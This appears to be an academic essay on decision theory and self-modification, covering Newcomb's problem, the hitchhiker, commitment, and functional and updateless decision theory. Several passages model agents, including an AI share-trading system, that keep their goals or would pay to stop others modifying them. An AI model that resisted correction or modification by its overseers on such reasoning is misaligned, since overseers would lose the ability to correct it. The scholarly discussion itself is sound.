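This is true of every policy, and the agent can install any of them. If it maximises expected utility, it will install the one with the highest V(π), which is by definition the optimal policy. If there are infinitely many policies and none is best, it can still get as close as it likes to the upper limit.

The agent can reach this result by stepwise maximisation, because installing the policy is the best act available at that moment. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, becoming a one-boxer causes the predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky points out that all decision theories recommend the change if it comes before the predictor looks. A CDT agent would make the change even though it knows that an unmodified agent would also take the other $1,000 once the box was full.

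Under EDT, the proof also needs the assumption that choosing a policy gives the agent no news about things the policy doesn't affect. In an example from Yudkowsky, a clinical trial gives people one of two sodas at random. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it will later receive $1,000,000. The other creates a desire for vanilla and brings no such reward. Everyone then chooses an ice cream, and those who choose vanilla get $1,000. Of the people who choose each flavour, 90 per cent drank the matching soda. After drinking, the assumption fails. An EDT agent then expects $900,000 if it chooses chocolate and $101,000 if it chooses vanilla, so it chooses chocolate. Before drinking, the assumption holds, because the agent's choice of policy is no evidence about which soda it will get. It then values the vanilla policy at $501,000 and the chocolate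 policy at $500,000, so it would bind itself to vanilla.

The agent must also judge every policy by the goals it has now. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that finds a bug that lets it replace its goal of winning with one that any position fully satisfies. If the program rates the future by the goals it will have at that point, it makes the change and no longer has a reason to play well. If it rates the future by its present goal, it predicts that the change would make it lose games, so it keeps the goal.

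### Changes that are hidden, temporary or expensive

Yudkowsky discusses a game by the philosopher Edward McClennen that shows what can happen when nobody sees the change. Row first decides whether to trust or guard against Column, and then Column decides whether to share or grab. The table gives Row's payoff first.

| | Column shares | Column grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row guards | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

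Whatever Row does, Column gets 1 more by grabbing than by sharing. Row expects Column to grab and therefore guards, so each gets 2. If Column installs a policy of sharing and Row sees it, Row trusts Column, and Column gets 3. But if Row doesn't see the change, Row still guards, and Column gets 1 by sharing, its worst result in the table. A safer policy for Column is to share if Row trusts and grab if Row guards. If Row sees this policy, Row trusts, because that gives Row 4 instead of 2. If Row misses it, Row guards and Column gets 2, the same as without the change.

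In Newcomb's problem, no such precaution is available. If the predictor can't see the agent's policy at all, becoming a one-boxer simply costs $1,000.

A visible change can still fail if it doesn't last. In Schelling's example, the seller could offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise. The third person would have reason to accept, because they would get nothing from that sale. The buyer could make this harder by betting with many people, since the seller would have to negotiate with all of them. Commitments can also differ in strength. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) models bargainers who can back down at a loss, and finds that their ability to commit depends on what they demand.

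An agent's power to modify itself can cause the same trouble. Suppose a hitchhiker in the desert installs a policy of paying the driver $1,000 in town, but can reconsider once there using its old decision rule. It would remove the policy and save the $1,000. A driver who understood this would leave it in the desert. A hitchhiker who could modify itself only once would get the ride. The policy therefore has to cover the hitchhiker's later changes to itself as well as the payment.

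The change must also be free if the agent is to get the full benefit of the optimal policy. In McClennen's game, if Column has to spend 0.2 to commit itself, it gets 2.8, which is better than 2 but less than the 3 it would get if the change were free. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a two-boxer would pay up to $999,000 to become a one-boxer, and at any higher price it would remain a two-boxer. Schelling mentions a buyer who likes a house because it is near their business. The buyer could move the business so that the house really was worth only $16,000 to them, but they would then be no better off than if they had paid the higher price.

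### Policies without names

To make a change last, the agent needs policies that specify what it will do about future changes. Everitt and colleagues model each act as having two parts, an action in the world and the name of the policy the agent will use next. A policy lasts if it always names itself. But in this model, an agent can't have a name for every policy.

Suppose an agent has ten names for policies. At each step, it presses a left or right button and chooses a name to select its next policy. A policy can base the choice of button on the last name chosen, for example by pressing left after the first of the ten names and right after any other. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of doing this, so at least 1,014 policies have no name. Adding more names widens the gap, because n names allow at least 2ⁿ policies.

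The same is true even with infinitely many names. A contrary policy could take the last name chosen and press the button that the policy with that name would not press now. It differs from every named policy, because the two press different buttons when that policy's name has just been chosen. Everitt and colleagues make the argument in terms of size, showing that if every policy in the set Π had its own name, the size of Π would have to be more than 2 to the power of its own size, which is impossible.

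This limit weakens the proof less than it might seem, because the agent needs only the optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues show that in their model an optimal policy exists and we can assume it has a name. They assume that neither the agent's utility nor what it observes depends on the changes it makes to itself, so an optimal policy doesn't have to respond to past names. If observers care only about how an agent behaves towards the rest of the world, the agent could even have a name for every possible rule of outward behaviour, as long as each rule ignored past changes and always named itself. But the agent could never win a prize offered only to those with the contrary policy.

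Under the same assumption, Everitt and colleagues prove that a perfect maximiser makes only harmless changes to itself if it foresees the consequences of each change and judges them by its present goals. Its expected utility stays as high as under its original policy. So where nobody can look inside the agent, the power to modify itself doesn't make a perfect decision-maker better off. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) keep that assumption and find that the result fails for agents that choose slightly imperfectly. When others do look inside, what the agent observes can depend on the policy it has installed, so self-modification can benefit even a perfect agent.

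### Changing too late

Suppose a predictor examines a CDT agent at six o'clock and fills the boxes. The agent learns about Newcomb's problem only at seven, when it can modify itself perfectly. The opaque box is already full or empty, so the agent calculates that becoming a one-boxer would only lose it $1,000. It therefore stays as it is, and would pay up to $1,000 to stop anyone from turning it into a one-boxer. At five o'clock, before the prediction, it would have paid up to $999,000 for the same change.

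Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show the effect of timing with an agent that is going to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Events take place in this order:

- t = 1: the agent has a chance to modify itself.
- t = 2: someone makes a copy of the agent.
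- t = 3: the agent and its copy each have a chance to modify themselves.
- t = 4: they play against each other.

If a CDT agent reaches t = 4 unchanged, it assigns probability p to the other player cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so both players defect and get 1. At t = 1, the agent can predict this, and it knows that its copy will inherit any policy it installs now. If it installs cooperation, both players will cooperate and get 2, so it makes the change.

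Suppose instead that the agent misses this chance. At t = 3, each player treats the other's decision about whether to change as independent of its own. Whatever the value of p, becoming a cooperator is again worth 2p and remaining a defector is worth 2p + 1, so neither changes and both get 1. Because the players are identical, if one had changed, the other would have too, but CDT ignores this connection because it isn't causal. The agent has the same goals, power and knowledge of the game at t = 1 and t = 3, but its choice can cause the other player to cooperate only at t = 1.

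If the agent installs cooperation at t = 1, it must still keep that policy when it can change again at t = 3. If both players reconsidered using their old rule, each would go back to defecting in the hope of getting 3, and both would get 1.

From this example, Soares and Fallenstein work out what a CDT agent would become if it could install any decision rule. After the change, it would do whatever would have been best given what its choices could causally affect at the moment it changed. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, this successor, called Son-of-CDT, takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined Son-of-CDT itself. It takes both boxes if the predictor examined the original CDT agent and worked out from it what the successor would do, even if that predictor is just as accurate. Any agents that Son-of-CDT creates will also judge causal effects from the moment of the original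 change.

The CDT agent includes this exception because, when it designs its successor, it treats any earlier examination as settled. It calculates that taking both boxes after such an examination earns an extra $1,000 and can't affect what is in them. Yet a successor that always took one box would find the million in both cases, if the predictor was accurate.

Son-of-CDT can make the exception only if it can tell when the predictor examined the agent. Suppose it can't, and the CDT agent assigns probability w to the examination having already happened. Installing a policy of always taking one box gains $999,000 if the examination is still to come and loses $1,000 if it has already happened. The agent therefore installs this policy whenever w is below 0.999. An accurate predictor that had already examined the agent would have expected this and filled the box.

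Soares and Fallenstein describe a kind of blackmail in which changing itself early doesn't help a CDT agent. An AI system has become rich by trading shares. A researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the system at least $150 million each, unless the system pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if almost certain of being paid. Once the virus is out, a CDT system pays, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. If the researcher is going to examine the system tomorrow, the system should bind itself today to refuse. The researcher will then see that the threat would fail, and won't release the virus.

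In the version called Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the system's original source code. The system gets a chance to modify itself before the researcher decides what to do, and the researcher knows this. A CDT system reasons that its choice can't affect what the researcher predicts from the original code, and that binding itself to refuse would cost it another $50 million if the researcher releases the virus. So it leaves itself unchanged. The researcher predicts this from the code and collects $100 million. A CDT system that was sure the virus was coming might even pay $49 million to stop someone from making it refuse.

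Soares and Fallenstein argue that the system wouldn't bind itself against this threat even if it had the chance before the researcher obtained the code. It knows that the researcher will reason from the original code, which its change won't affect. A change therefore counts as coming "before anyone looks" only if it affects what the observers will look at. If they look at the agent's original design, the agent can never make such a change, though its designer could have given it a different decision rule from the start.

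Timing matters under EDT as well. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a share-trading system estimates a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the system perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher demands $100 million if either there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and the system will refuse, and tells the system about this arrangement when making the demand. Under EDT, the system pays, because paying would mean that there is no scandal. On average, a system with this policy loses $100.2 million, because it pays in 99.6 per cent of cases and suffers the scandal in the rest, while one that always refuses loses only $0.6 million.

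Before hearing from the researcher, an EDT system would install a policy of refusing, because this choice gives it no evidence about the scandal. After getting the demand, it wouldn't make the same change, because it would take doing so as proof of a scandal. A CDT system also wouldn't make the change at that point, but because it believes the change can no longer influence the researcher.

An agent that changes early may not know which situation it will face. Schwarz imagines a problem called Newcomb's Revenge, with the same two boxes. This time, a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here. But people who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000, and those who would take both get $1,001,000. Suppose an agent gives probability a to facing the original problem and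 b to facing the Revenge, with perfect prediction in both. Becoming a one-boxer in the original problem then gains

a × $999,000 − b × $1,000,000.

This is worthwhile only if the original problem is more likely than the Revenge. Schwarz doubts we can say which is more likely without knowing more about the world. A commenter replied that people reward trustworthiness all the time, whereas demons who punish it are rare. Schwarz answered that people also care about things like integrity and their reputation, so everyday cases may not have the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem. The proof still applies if the agent is unsure what it will face, because V(π) is an average over all the possibilities. But the policy with the best average may do badly in the situation the agent actually meets.

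### Rewards for values and thoughts

The mother who offers her child lunch in return for coming to find meat repulsive wants a change in the child's tastes, not just its policy. A child that could install any policy but couldn't change its tastes could stop eating meat for good and still not get lunch. Two children with the same policy can therefore get different results, so the policy has no single value V(π) and the proof doesn't apply.

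A child who could also change its values could accept the offer. It would have to decide by its present tastes whether a free lunch was worth losing the pleasure of eating meat. Changing its values can also be a way for an agent to install a policy. Everitt and colleagues note that, in the standard model without self-modification, every policy is the best one for some goal, such as the goal of following that policy. Someone who came to find meat repulsive would normally stop eating it, but the mother is offering the lunch in exchange for the repulsion itself.

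Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example. A superintelligence offers a parent box A, which contains $1,000, and box B, which contains $2,000. It will kill the parent's daughter unless the parent picks the box that comes first alphabetically, for that reason alone. Picking A in order to save her doesn't count, and the superintelligence can read the parent's thoughts. A human parent might be unable to stop thinking about the consequences. But a program that could rewrite its own code could add an exception that made it choose between labelled boxes alphabetically for one hour on a particular day, without considering the consequences.

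Yudkowsky doesn't think this counts against maximising expected utility, because the superintelligence rewards one way of thinking regardless of the choice it leads to. Most decision problems that philosophers discuss are fair, meaning that agents who act alike get the same outcome however they reasoned. Newcomb's problem is fair if the predictor is equally good at predicting everyone and responds only to what they will choose.

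Even complete control over its thoughts and values wouldn't help an agent if others objected to self-modification itself. Suppose a predictor leaves the opaque box empty for any agent that has ever changed how it decides. A two-boxer that becomes a one-boxer then gets nothing, because it takes only the empty box and leaves the $1,000 behind. It would do better to stay a two-boxer and take the $1,000. An agent that had always been a one-boxer would find the million dollars in the box, even though its policy is the same as the modified agent's.

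## Whether an agent can do as well without modifying itself

An agent that has always been a one-boxer doesn't need to modify itself to become one. This is a problem for the argument's third premise, which holds that only self-modification can close the gap between stepwise maximisation and the optimal policy. Several philosophers have proposed decision rules that would keep an agent to the optimal policy without self-modification. The hardest thing for them to explain is why someone whose goals haven't changed would hand over $1,000 at the cash machine after the ride is over.

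### Acting on an intention that was worth having

David Gauthier's answer, constrained maximisation, starts from intentions. MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* describes two versions. In the first, from the 1980s, forming an intention is rational if having it maximises expected utility, and carrying out an intention is rational if forming it was. The hitchhiker gains from intending to pay, because the driver can see the intention, so paying in town is rational too. By the same reasoning, a leader who threatened retaliation should retaliate if the threat fails, although this only adds to the harm.

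Gauthier later found that last result unacceptable. In his second theory, from 1994, people should carry out an intention only if they will still be better off than if they had never formed it. A hitchhiker who pays passes this test, because they have lost $1,000 but are alive. A leader who retaliates fails it, because they end up worse off than after the attack alone. Gauthier therefore accepts assurances but rejects threats, which means giving up the optimal policy in cases like the earlier deterrence example.

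MacIntosh's main objection, the reversion problem, applies to both versions. Once the hitchhiker is in town, the intention to pay has already secured the ride. If people should have whatever intentions serve their goals, and the hitchhiker's goals haven't changed, the hitchhiker should now intend to keep the money. A driver who understands this will expect the change of mind. Gauthier replied in correspondence that someone who drops commitments in this way doesn't have the most advantageous way of deliberating. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks that no way of deliberating can be stable unless the person's aims change.

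MacIntosh concludes that the hitchhiker's aims must change. In the desert, they should come to care more about keeping this promise than about $1,000. Once they are in town, paying best serves their new aims, and they have no reason to change back, because that would be a loss by those aims. They would reconsider only if they found they had been wrong about something, such as the driver's ability to read them. MacIntosh also argues that any theory forbidding such changes contradicts itself. If people must do whatever advances their aims, then a leader who could arrange to be brainwashed into wanting to retaliate ought to arrange it. But if intending to retaliate is irrational, the leader also ought not to arrange it.

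This defends the third premise. MacIntosh's hitchhiker is still a stepwise maximiser and gets the ride only by changing what they want.

### Carrying out the plan

Strotz's people foresee that they will not follow some plans, so they choose among the ones they will actually carry out. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice instead. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if another act looks better when the time comes. It pays the driver because paying is part of the plan.

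A commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) points out that a sophisticated agent never departs from its plans. In the desert, it doesn't plan to pay, because it knows it wouldn't. But the best plan is not among those it can carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007, revised May 2025) describes the general problem as a series of choices that serves someone badly even though each choice seems well suited to their concerns.

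The obvious objection to resolute choice is that the agent at the cash machine would rather keep the money, and acting against one's own preference seems irrational. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines two kinds of reply. The first is that it can be rational not to reconsider a decision, and an agent that doesn't reconsider never makes the comparison that favours keeping the money. People often have good reason not to reconsider, because thinking takes time and temptation distorts judgement. But a perfect decision-maker calculates instantly and without error, so it would need some other reason. The second reply is that we should assess whole ways of deliberating, and count an act as rational if it comes from a beneficial one. This is close to Gauthier's view, and MacIntosh's reversion problem seems to arise again.

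It also isn't clear what resoluteness is. Another comment under Soto's post observes that McClennen's resoluteness sometimes seems to be an ability to make internal commitments, and sometimes a sensitivity to what came before. Making an internal commitment in the desert is a kind of self-modification, because the agent binds itself. But an agent that has always treated its earlier plans as reasons for acting can pay without having changed.

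Some recent work in statistics supports the opposite approach. A statistician can choose a rule for turning data into decisions before seeing the data. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives examples in which reasonable researchers and policymakers would want to abandon such a rule once they have the data. It describes an advantage of standards that select only rules that remain best whatever the data turn out to be, which is that nobody then has a reason to depart from them. Under this requirement, the hitchhiker could not plan to pay. The requirement makes plans credible by excluding those that the agent would later want to break. A resolute agent does not need to exclude them, because it makes its plans credible by keeping them.

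### A decision with two effects

Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, argues that even followers of CDT should take one box and drink Kavka's toxin. The usual causal analysis starts from the agent's act, and nothing earlier can depend on it. Spohn adds the decision behind the act as a separate event, with its own causes and effects. If you decide before midnight to drink the toxin, your decision causes both the scanner's detection of it and your drinking the toxin the next afternoon. Deciding to drink is the better choice when both effects are considered together.

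The decision causes both the brain scan's result and the drinking the next day. If we leave the decision out of the diagram, the drinking wrongly appears to influence the earlier scan. The hitchhiker's case has the same structure. A decision made in the desert causes both the driver's judgement and the later payment, so a CDT agent that evaluates the decision by all its effects decides to pay.

This works only if the agent doesn't decide again in town. Spohn accepts this, and argues that nobody can really have decided to do something if they expect to decide about it again later. People often make plans at night and carry them out in the morning without deciding again. But a perfect decision-maker facing the toxin can still work out that not drinking would be better, and the reversion problem returns unless something stops it from acting on that result.

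Newcomb's problem is harder for Spohn, because people usually hear about the boxes after the predictor has made its forecast. Ellery Eells had suggested that some unknown earlier factor influences both the forecast and the decision. In that case, once you know what you have decided, your act tells you nothing more about the forecast, and you should take both boxes. Spohn thinks the forecast can depend on the decision itself, because a rational person may have been committed to one box all along and discover this only on reflection. Similarly, you have probably believed for years that no polar bears live wild in Africa without ever having thought about it. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of the account. Schwarz interprets it as a proposal for pre-emptive binding, in which people turn themselves into blind one-boxers before they know they will ever meet a predictor.

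### Choosing the result of a calculation

In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent treats its choice as the result of an abstract calculation that others may also be carrying out. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, develop this idea with the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336, the other will almost certainly show the same, although neither affects the other. A predictor with an accurate model of an agent is like the second calculator. Functional decision theory (FDT) therefore tells the agent to compare what the world would be like if its decision procedure gave one result or another, allowing everything that depends on that procedure to vary with it:

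FDT: choose the a that maximises Σ P(s, supposing the procedure results in a) × U(s, a)

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, this formula values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, as EDT does. FDT and EDT can disagree when a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so an FDT agent treats its chance of cancer as the same whatever it chooses, and smokes if it enjoys smoking.

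An FDT agent also pays the driver. In town, it reasons that if its procedure led it to refuse, the driver would probably have foreseen this and left it in the desert. If the driver is right 99 per cent of the time, paying is worth $989,010 and refusing $10,000. The agent knows that it is safe, but it doesn't use that knowledge the way CDT and EDT require.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. An EDT agent would take both boxes once it saw them full, so it would pay for a blindfold. An FDT agent takes only one box, even without a blindfold. They say that FDT agents don't need binding commitments, because they can "simply adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly". If they are right, the third premise is false.

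Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent considers which complete policy looked best before it observed anything, and does what that policy prescribes for the situation it now observes. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* notes that *Embedded Agency* sums this up as doing whatever would have seemed wisest before. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to state FDT in terms of policies. If an updateless agent understands the driver, it pays because paying was the better policy from the start.

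The main technical objection concerns the supposition in the formula. If the agent's procedure results in paying, supposing that it results in refusing is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is 3,159. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the driver would have rescued the agent anyway. It is also unclear what else should stay fixed, because if the procedure gave a different result in one problem, it might also give different results in others. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no full account of such reasoning, but they regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians, for instance, reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory.

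This reply works better for mathematicians than for a perfect decision-maker, which makes no arithmetic errors and has no unproved conjectures. But such an agent can avoid the problem if it already has a model like the Newcomblike decision process, where rewards and transitions take the policy as an input. It can then compare the values for different policies, as it would for any other function, without imagining that mathematics is different. Similarly, Schwarz suggests that the agent could suppose it is the kind of agent that refuses, which is false but possible.

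### Paying after losing a coin toss

These proposals differ more sharply on the counterfactual mugging than on the hitchhiker. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 after heads. You first hear about the arrangement when the coin has landed heads and the predictor asks for the money.

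Before the toss, with a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

while the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is still the better policy if the predictor is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time. But you have already lost the toss, and paying will now only cost you $100. A hitchhiker who pays has at least had the ride. Here, someone who pays gets nothing in return, and the $10,000 was available only in a case that didn't happen.

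| Way of choosing | Hitchhiker in town | Counterfactual mugging after heads |
|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT, act by act | Refuses | Refuses |
| Gauthier's first theory | Pays | Pays if it formed the intention before the toss |
| Gauthier's second theory | Pays | Refuses |
| MacIntosh's revised aims | Pays if its aims changed in the desert | Pays if its aims changed before the toss |
| Resolute choice | Pays | Pays if it planned to before the toss |
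| Spohn's early decision | Pays | Pays if it was already committed |
| Timeless decision theory | Pays | Refuses |
| Updateless and functional decision theory | Pays | Pays |

The table assumes that agents follow each theory as stated, and it leaves the reversion problem aside. Gauthier's second theory treats the payment like retaliation after a failed threat, because the person who pays ends up worse off than if they had never intended to pay. An agent using timeless decision theory takes into account that the ride depended on its choice. The coin toss didn't, so the agent accepts that it has lost and keeps its $100. Resolute agents need to have made a plan, and nobody made one here. An updateless agent doesn't need to have thought about the problem before, because it can work out after the toss which policy would have looked best beforehand, and follow that.

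A commenter on Soto's post proposes testing a decision theory by asking whether an agent that could switch to any other theory would keep the one it has. A sophisticated agent fails this test because, before the toss, it would turn itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent has no reason to change, since it would pay anyway.

### Schwarz's cases against functional decision theory

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms. In one case, you have done something that would ruin you if it became known, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in such a situation again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane, because you are already being blackmailed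 and refusing can't change that.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* adapts an even harsher case from the philosopher Will MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box is transparent and contains a real bomb. A predictor, now dead, put the real bomb there because it expected this person to take the right-hand box on seeing it. Otherwise, it would have left the left-hand box empty. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. Someone whose policy is to take the left-hand box, bomb or no bomb, will almost always find it empty and avoid the cleaning. This is the better policy unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as a few hours of cleaning. So an FDT agent who sees the bomb still takes the left-hand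 box and burns to death.

Schwarz says that whether FDT agents still do better overall depends on how we measure success. Among people already facing a blackmailer or a bomb, those who follow CDT do much better. FDT agents do better only if we also count how rarely they get into such situations. A commenter argued that we should count this, because with a perfect predictor an FDT agent would never face the blackmailer. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but thinks it fairer to compare how agents do in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them. Sjölander complains more generally that decision theorists often say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance.

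If the question is whether an agent can earn as much as any policy can, then policies are judged by their expected value. That value includes a policy's effect on which situations arise, so refusing the blackmailer and taking the left-hand box both count as successes. Schwarz's cases show how badly the best policy can turn out for someone unlucky, but they don't show that another policy has a higher expected value.

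An agent can lose out by following FDT if it gives weight to everyone who reasons as it does, instead of only those who respond to its policy. Another of Schwarz's cases shows this. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the father would probably have had none, and the man wouldn't exist. Since he would rather be miserable than not exist, FDT recommends that he have children. But his father didn't predict or inspect him, so the son's policy had no effect on what the father did. If we count only how others respond to the son's policy, his best policy is to have no children. The same commenter objected that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all chose misery. Schwarz answered that the father only has to be likely to have reasoned in the same way, and saw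 no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

Schwarz would build successful agents by giving CDT agents different desires. In a prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each serve 1 year if both stay silent and 5 if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves 10. A prisoner who cares equally about both sentences adds them up. If the other prisoner stays silent, silence gives a total of 2 years and confessing gives 10. If the other confesses, the total is 10 either way, so silence is never worse. Similarly, a blackmailer has little reason to target a proud person who would rather be ruined than give in. These agents don't need a new decision theory, and they don't need to modify themselves if they had these desires from the start. But they do well because they care about other things, so they don't show how an agent that cares only about money or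 survival could do equally well.

### What it costs to rely on early beliefs

An updateless agent chooses by the probabilities it had before it learned anything, but it can still learn. Replying to Soto, Yudkowsky describes this learning as reacting to news in the way the agent's past self would have wanted.

For example, suppose an agent starts out 99 per cent sure that the predictor's coin is fair, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it always lands heads. The agent watches 20 tosses, all heads. The coin then lands heads again, and the predictor asks for $100. By the agent's starting beliefs, the possibility that the coin is fair makes a policy of paying after 20 heads in a row worth 0.99 × (1/2)²⁰ × $4,950 on average, or about half a cent, because a fair coin so rarely produces such a run. The possibility that the coin always lands heads makes the policy lose 0.01 × $100 = $1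 on average. So the agent's original policy is already to refuse.

Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, but thinks the hard part is deciding in advance which information should change their behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who threatens to do $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000, and who makes the threat only after predicting that the agent will pay. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of agents who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an agent that believes this figure refuses. If the true figure is 1 per cent, refusing costs $10,000 on average.

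The agent might notice its mistake because it gets more threats than it expected. But if a few threats are enough to make it pay, a blackmailer who can read its policy has a reason to send a few. Whether the agent should let threats change its mind depends on how likely it originally thought it was to meet careless blackmailers and patient ones. Soto argues that no rule can settle such questions without relying on the agent's original beliefs. Soto thinks anyone who only wants the highest expected value by their original beliefs should be updateless, but in a complicated world those beliefs will leave out a great deal.

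An agent can also commit itself before it has finished thinking. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, with odd digits counting as heads. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit would value the policy of paying at $4,950, and might later regret calculating it. One commenter suggests that agents should always use the results of their calculations and be updateless only about what they observe. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation, or that other agents would give up the advantage of committing themselves early. This is less of a problem for a perfect decision-maker, which always knew the digit and so never had a reason to value paying at $4,950. But it still can't learn how many blackmailers are careless through calculation alone.

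### Built in from the start

Whether any of this refutes the third premise depends on how the agent came to choose as it does. Schwarz counts FDT, like Spohn's theory, as a form of pre-emptive binding. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* reaches a similar conclusion from a more sympathetic starting point. If it is worth binding yourself in advance against one blackmailer, you could go further and commit yourself, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to commit yourself to. After this "great commitment", you would act just like an FDT agent. You could pay the driver at the cash machine without believing that paying was the rational choice, because you would have become someone who pays.

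If an agent starts out as a stepwise maximiser, making the great commitment is self-modification, even if it takes only a moment's thought. The third premise is true of such an agent. It also has the limits of Son-of-CDT, because when it commits, it treats any earlier examination as settled. The essay argues that this hardly matters for people, since nobody has predicted their earlier selves closely enough to tell whether they would make the great commitment or had followed FDT from the start. It could matter for a program if someone else had a copy of its original code.

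An agent that was updateless from the beginning never has to modify itself. Its designer gave it that way of choosing, but a designer has to do the same for a stepwise maximiser, and nobody would call that self-modification. A more serious objection is that such an agent isn't Bayesian. In town, an updateless hitchhiker is certain that it is safe, as Bayes' rule requires, but it doesn't choose the act with the highest expected utility given that belief. A Bayesian agent, as usually defined, does choose that act, so it will refuse to pay if it chooses afresh in town and its goals haven't changed. Spohn's hitchhiker can be Bayesian and still pay, but only because it makes its one decision in the desert.

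The third premise therefore holds for a Bayesian agent that decides again at every step, but not for every perfect decision-maker. An agent with equally good information and arithmetic can follow the optimal policy from the start, and sometimes does better than one that has to modify itself. In Retro Blackmail, a CDT system leaves itself unchanged and ends up paying. A system whose original code was updateless would refuse to pay, so the researcher, having read that code, would never release the virus.

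## Whether missing the best outcome is a failure of rationality

According to the fourth premise, a Bayesian agent that can't modify itself is limited, because in some situations another policy would have earned more. The premise leaves open whether the agent earns less because it chooses badly, or chooses perfectly but lacks an opportunity or ability that others have. In the second case, missing the best outcome would be no more irrational than losing a fair lottery.

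### If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?

In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT usually leave with a million dollars and people who follow CDT with a thousand. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out an argument against CDT that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price built on this difference:

1. In Newcomb problems, people who take one box earn more on average than people who take both.
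2. Everyone can see this.
3. Taking one box therefore foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits people to the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxers end up richer, but deny that a two-boxer would have gained by choosing differently. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies, "When we made our choices, there were no millions to be had." He cites Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who argued in 1978 that irrational people will get rich if a good predictor rewards them for being predictably irrational. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, because the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward.

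James Joyce developed this reply in 1999 with two characters, Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it. Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were more like Irene. Rachel admits she does, since she would then be a millionaire. But she is wishing for the options Irene had, and still thinks Irene should have taken the $1,000. Rachel could not have got more than $1,000, whatever she did.

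Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* makes the same point with a variant called Bluecomb. An observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Blue has blue eyes and always takes one box, while green-eyed Green always takes both. Blue gets much richer, despite leaving $1,000 behind every time. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem looks for a brain property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. In his view, this property explains the one-boxers' wealth just as eye colour explains Blue's. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021) offers defenders of CDT another measure of success, the wealth people create in the long run instead of the wealth they have.

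The comparison with eye colour holds if the predictor relies on statistical groups, since Green would have green eyes under any policy. It is weaker if the predictor reads the policy itself, because a different policy would have earned the million.

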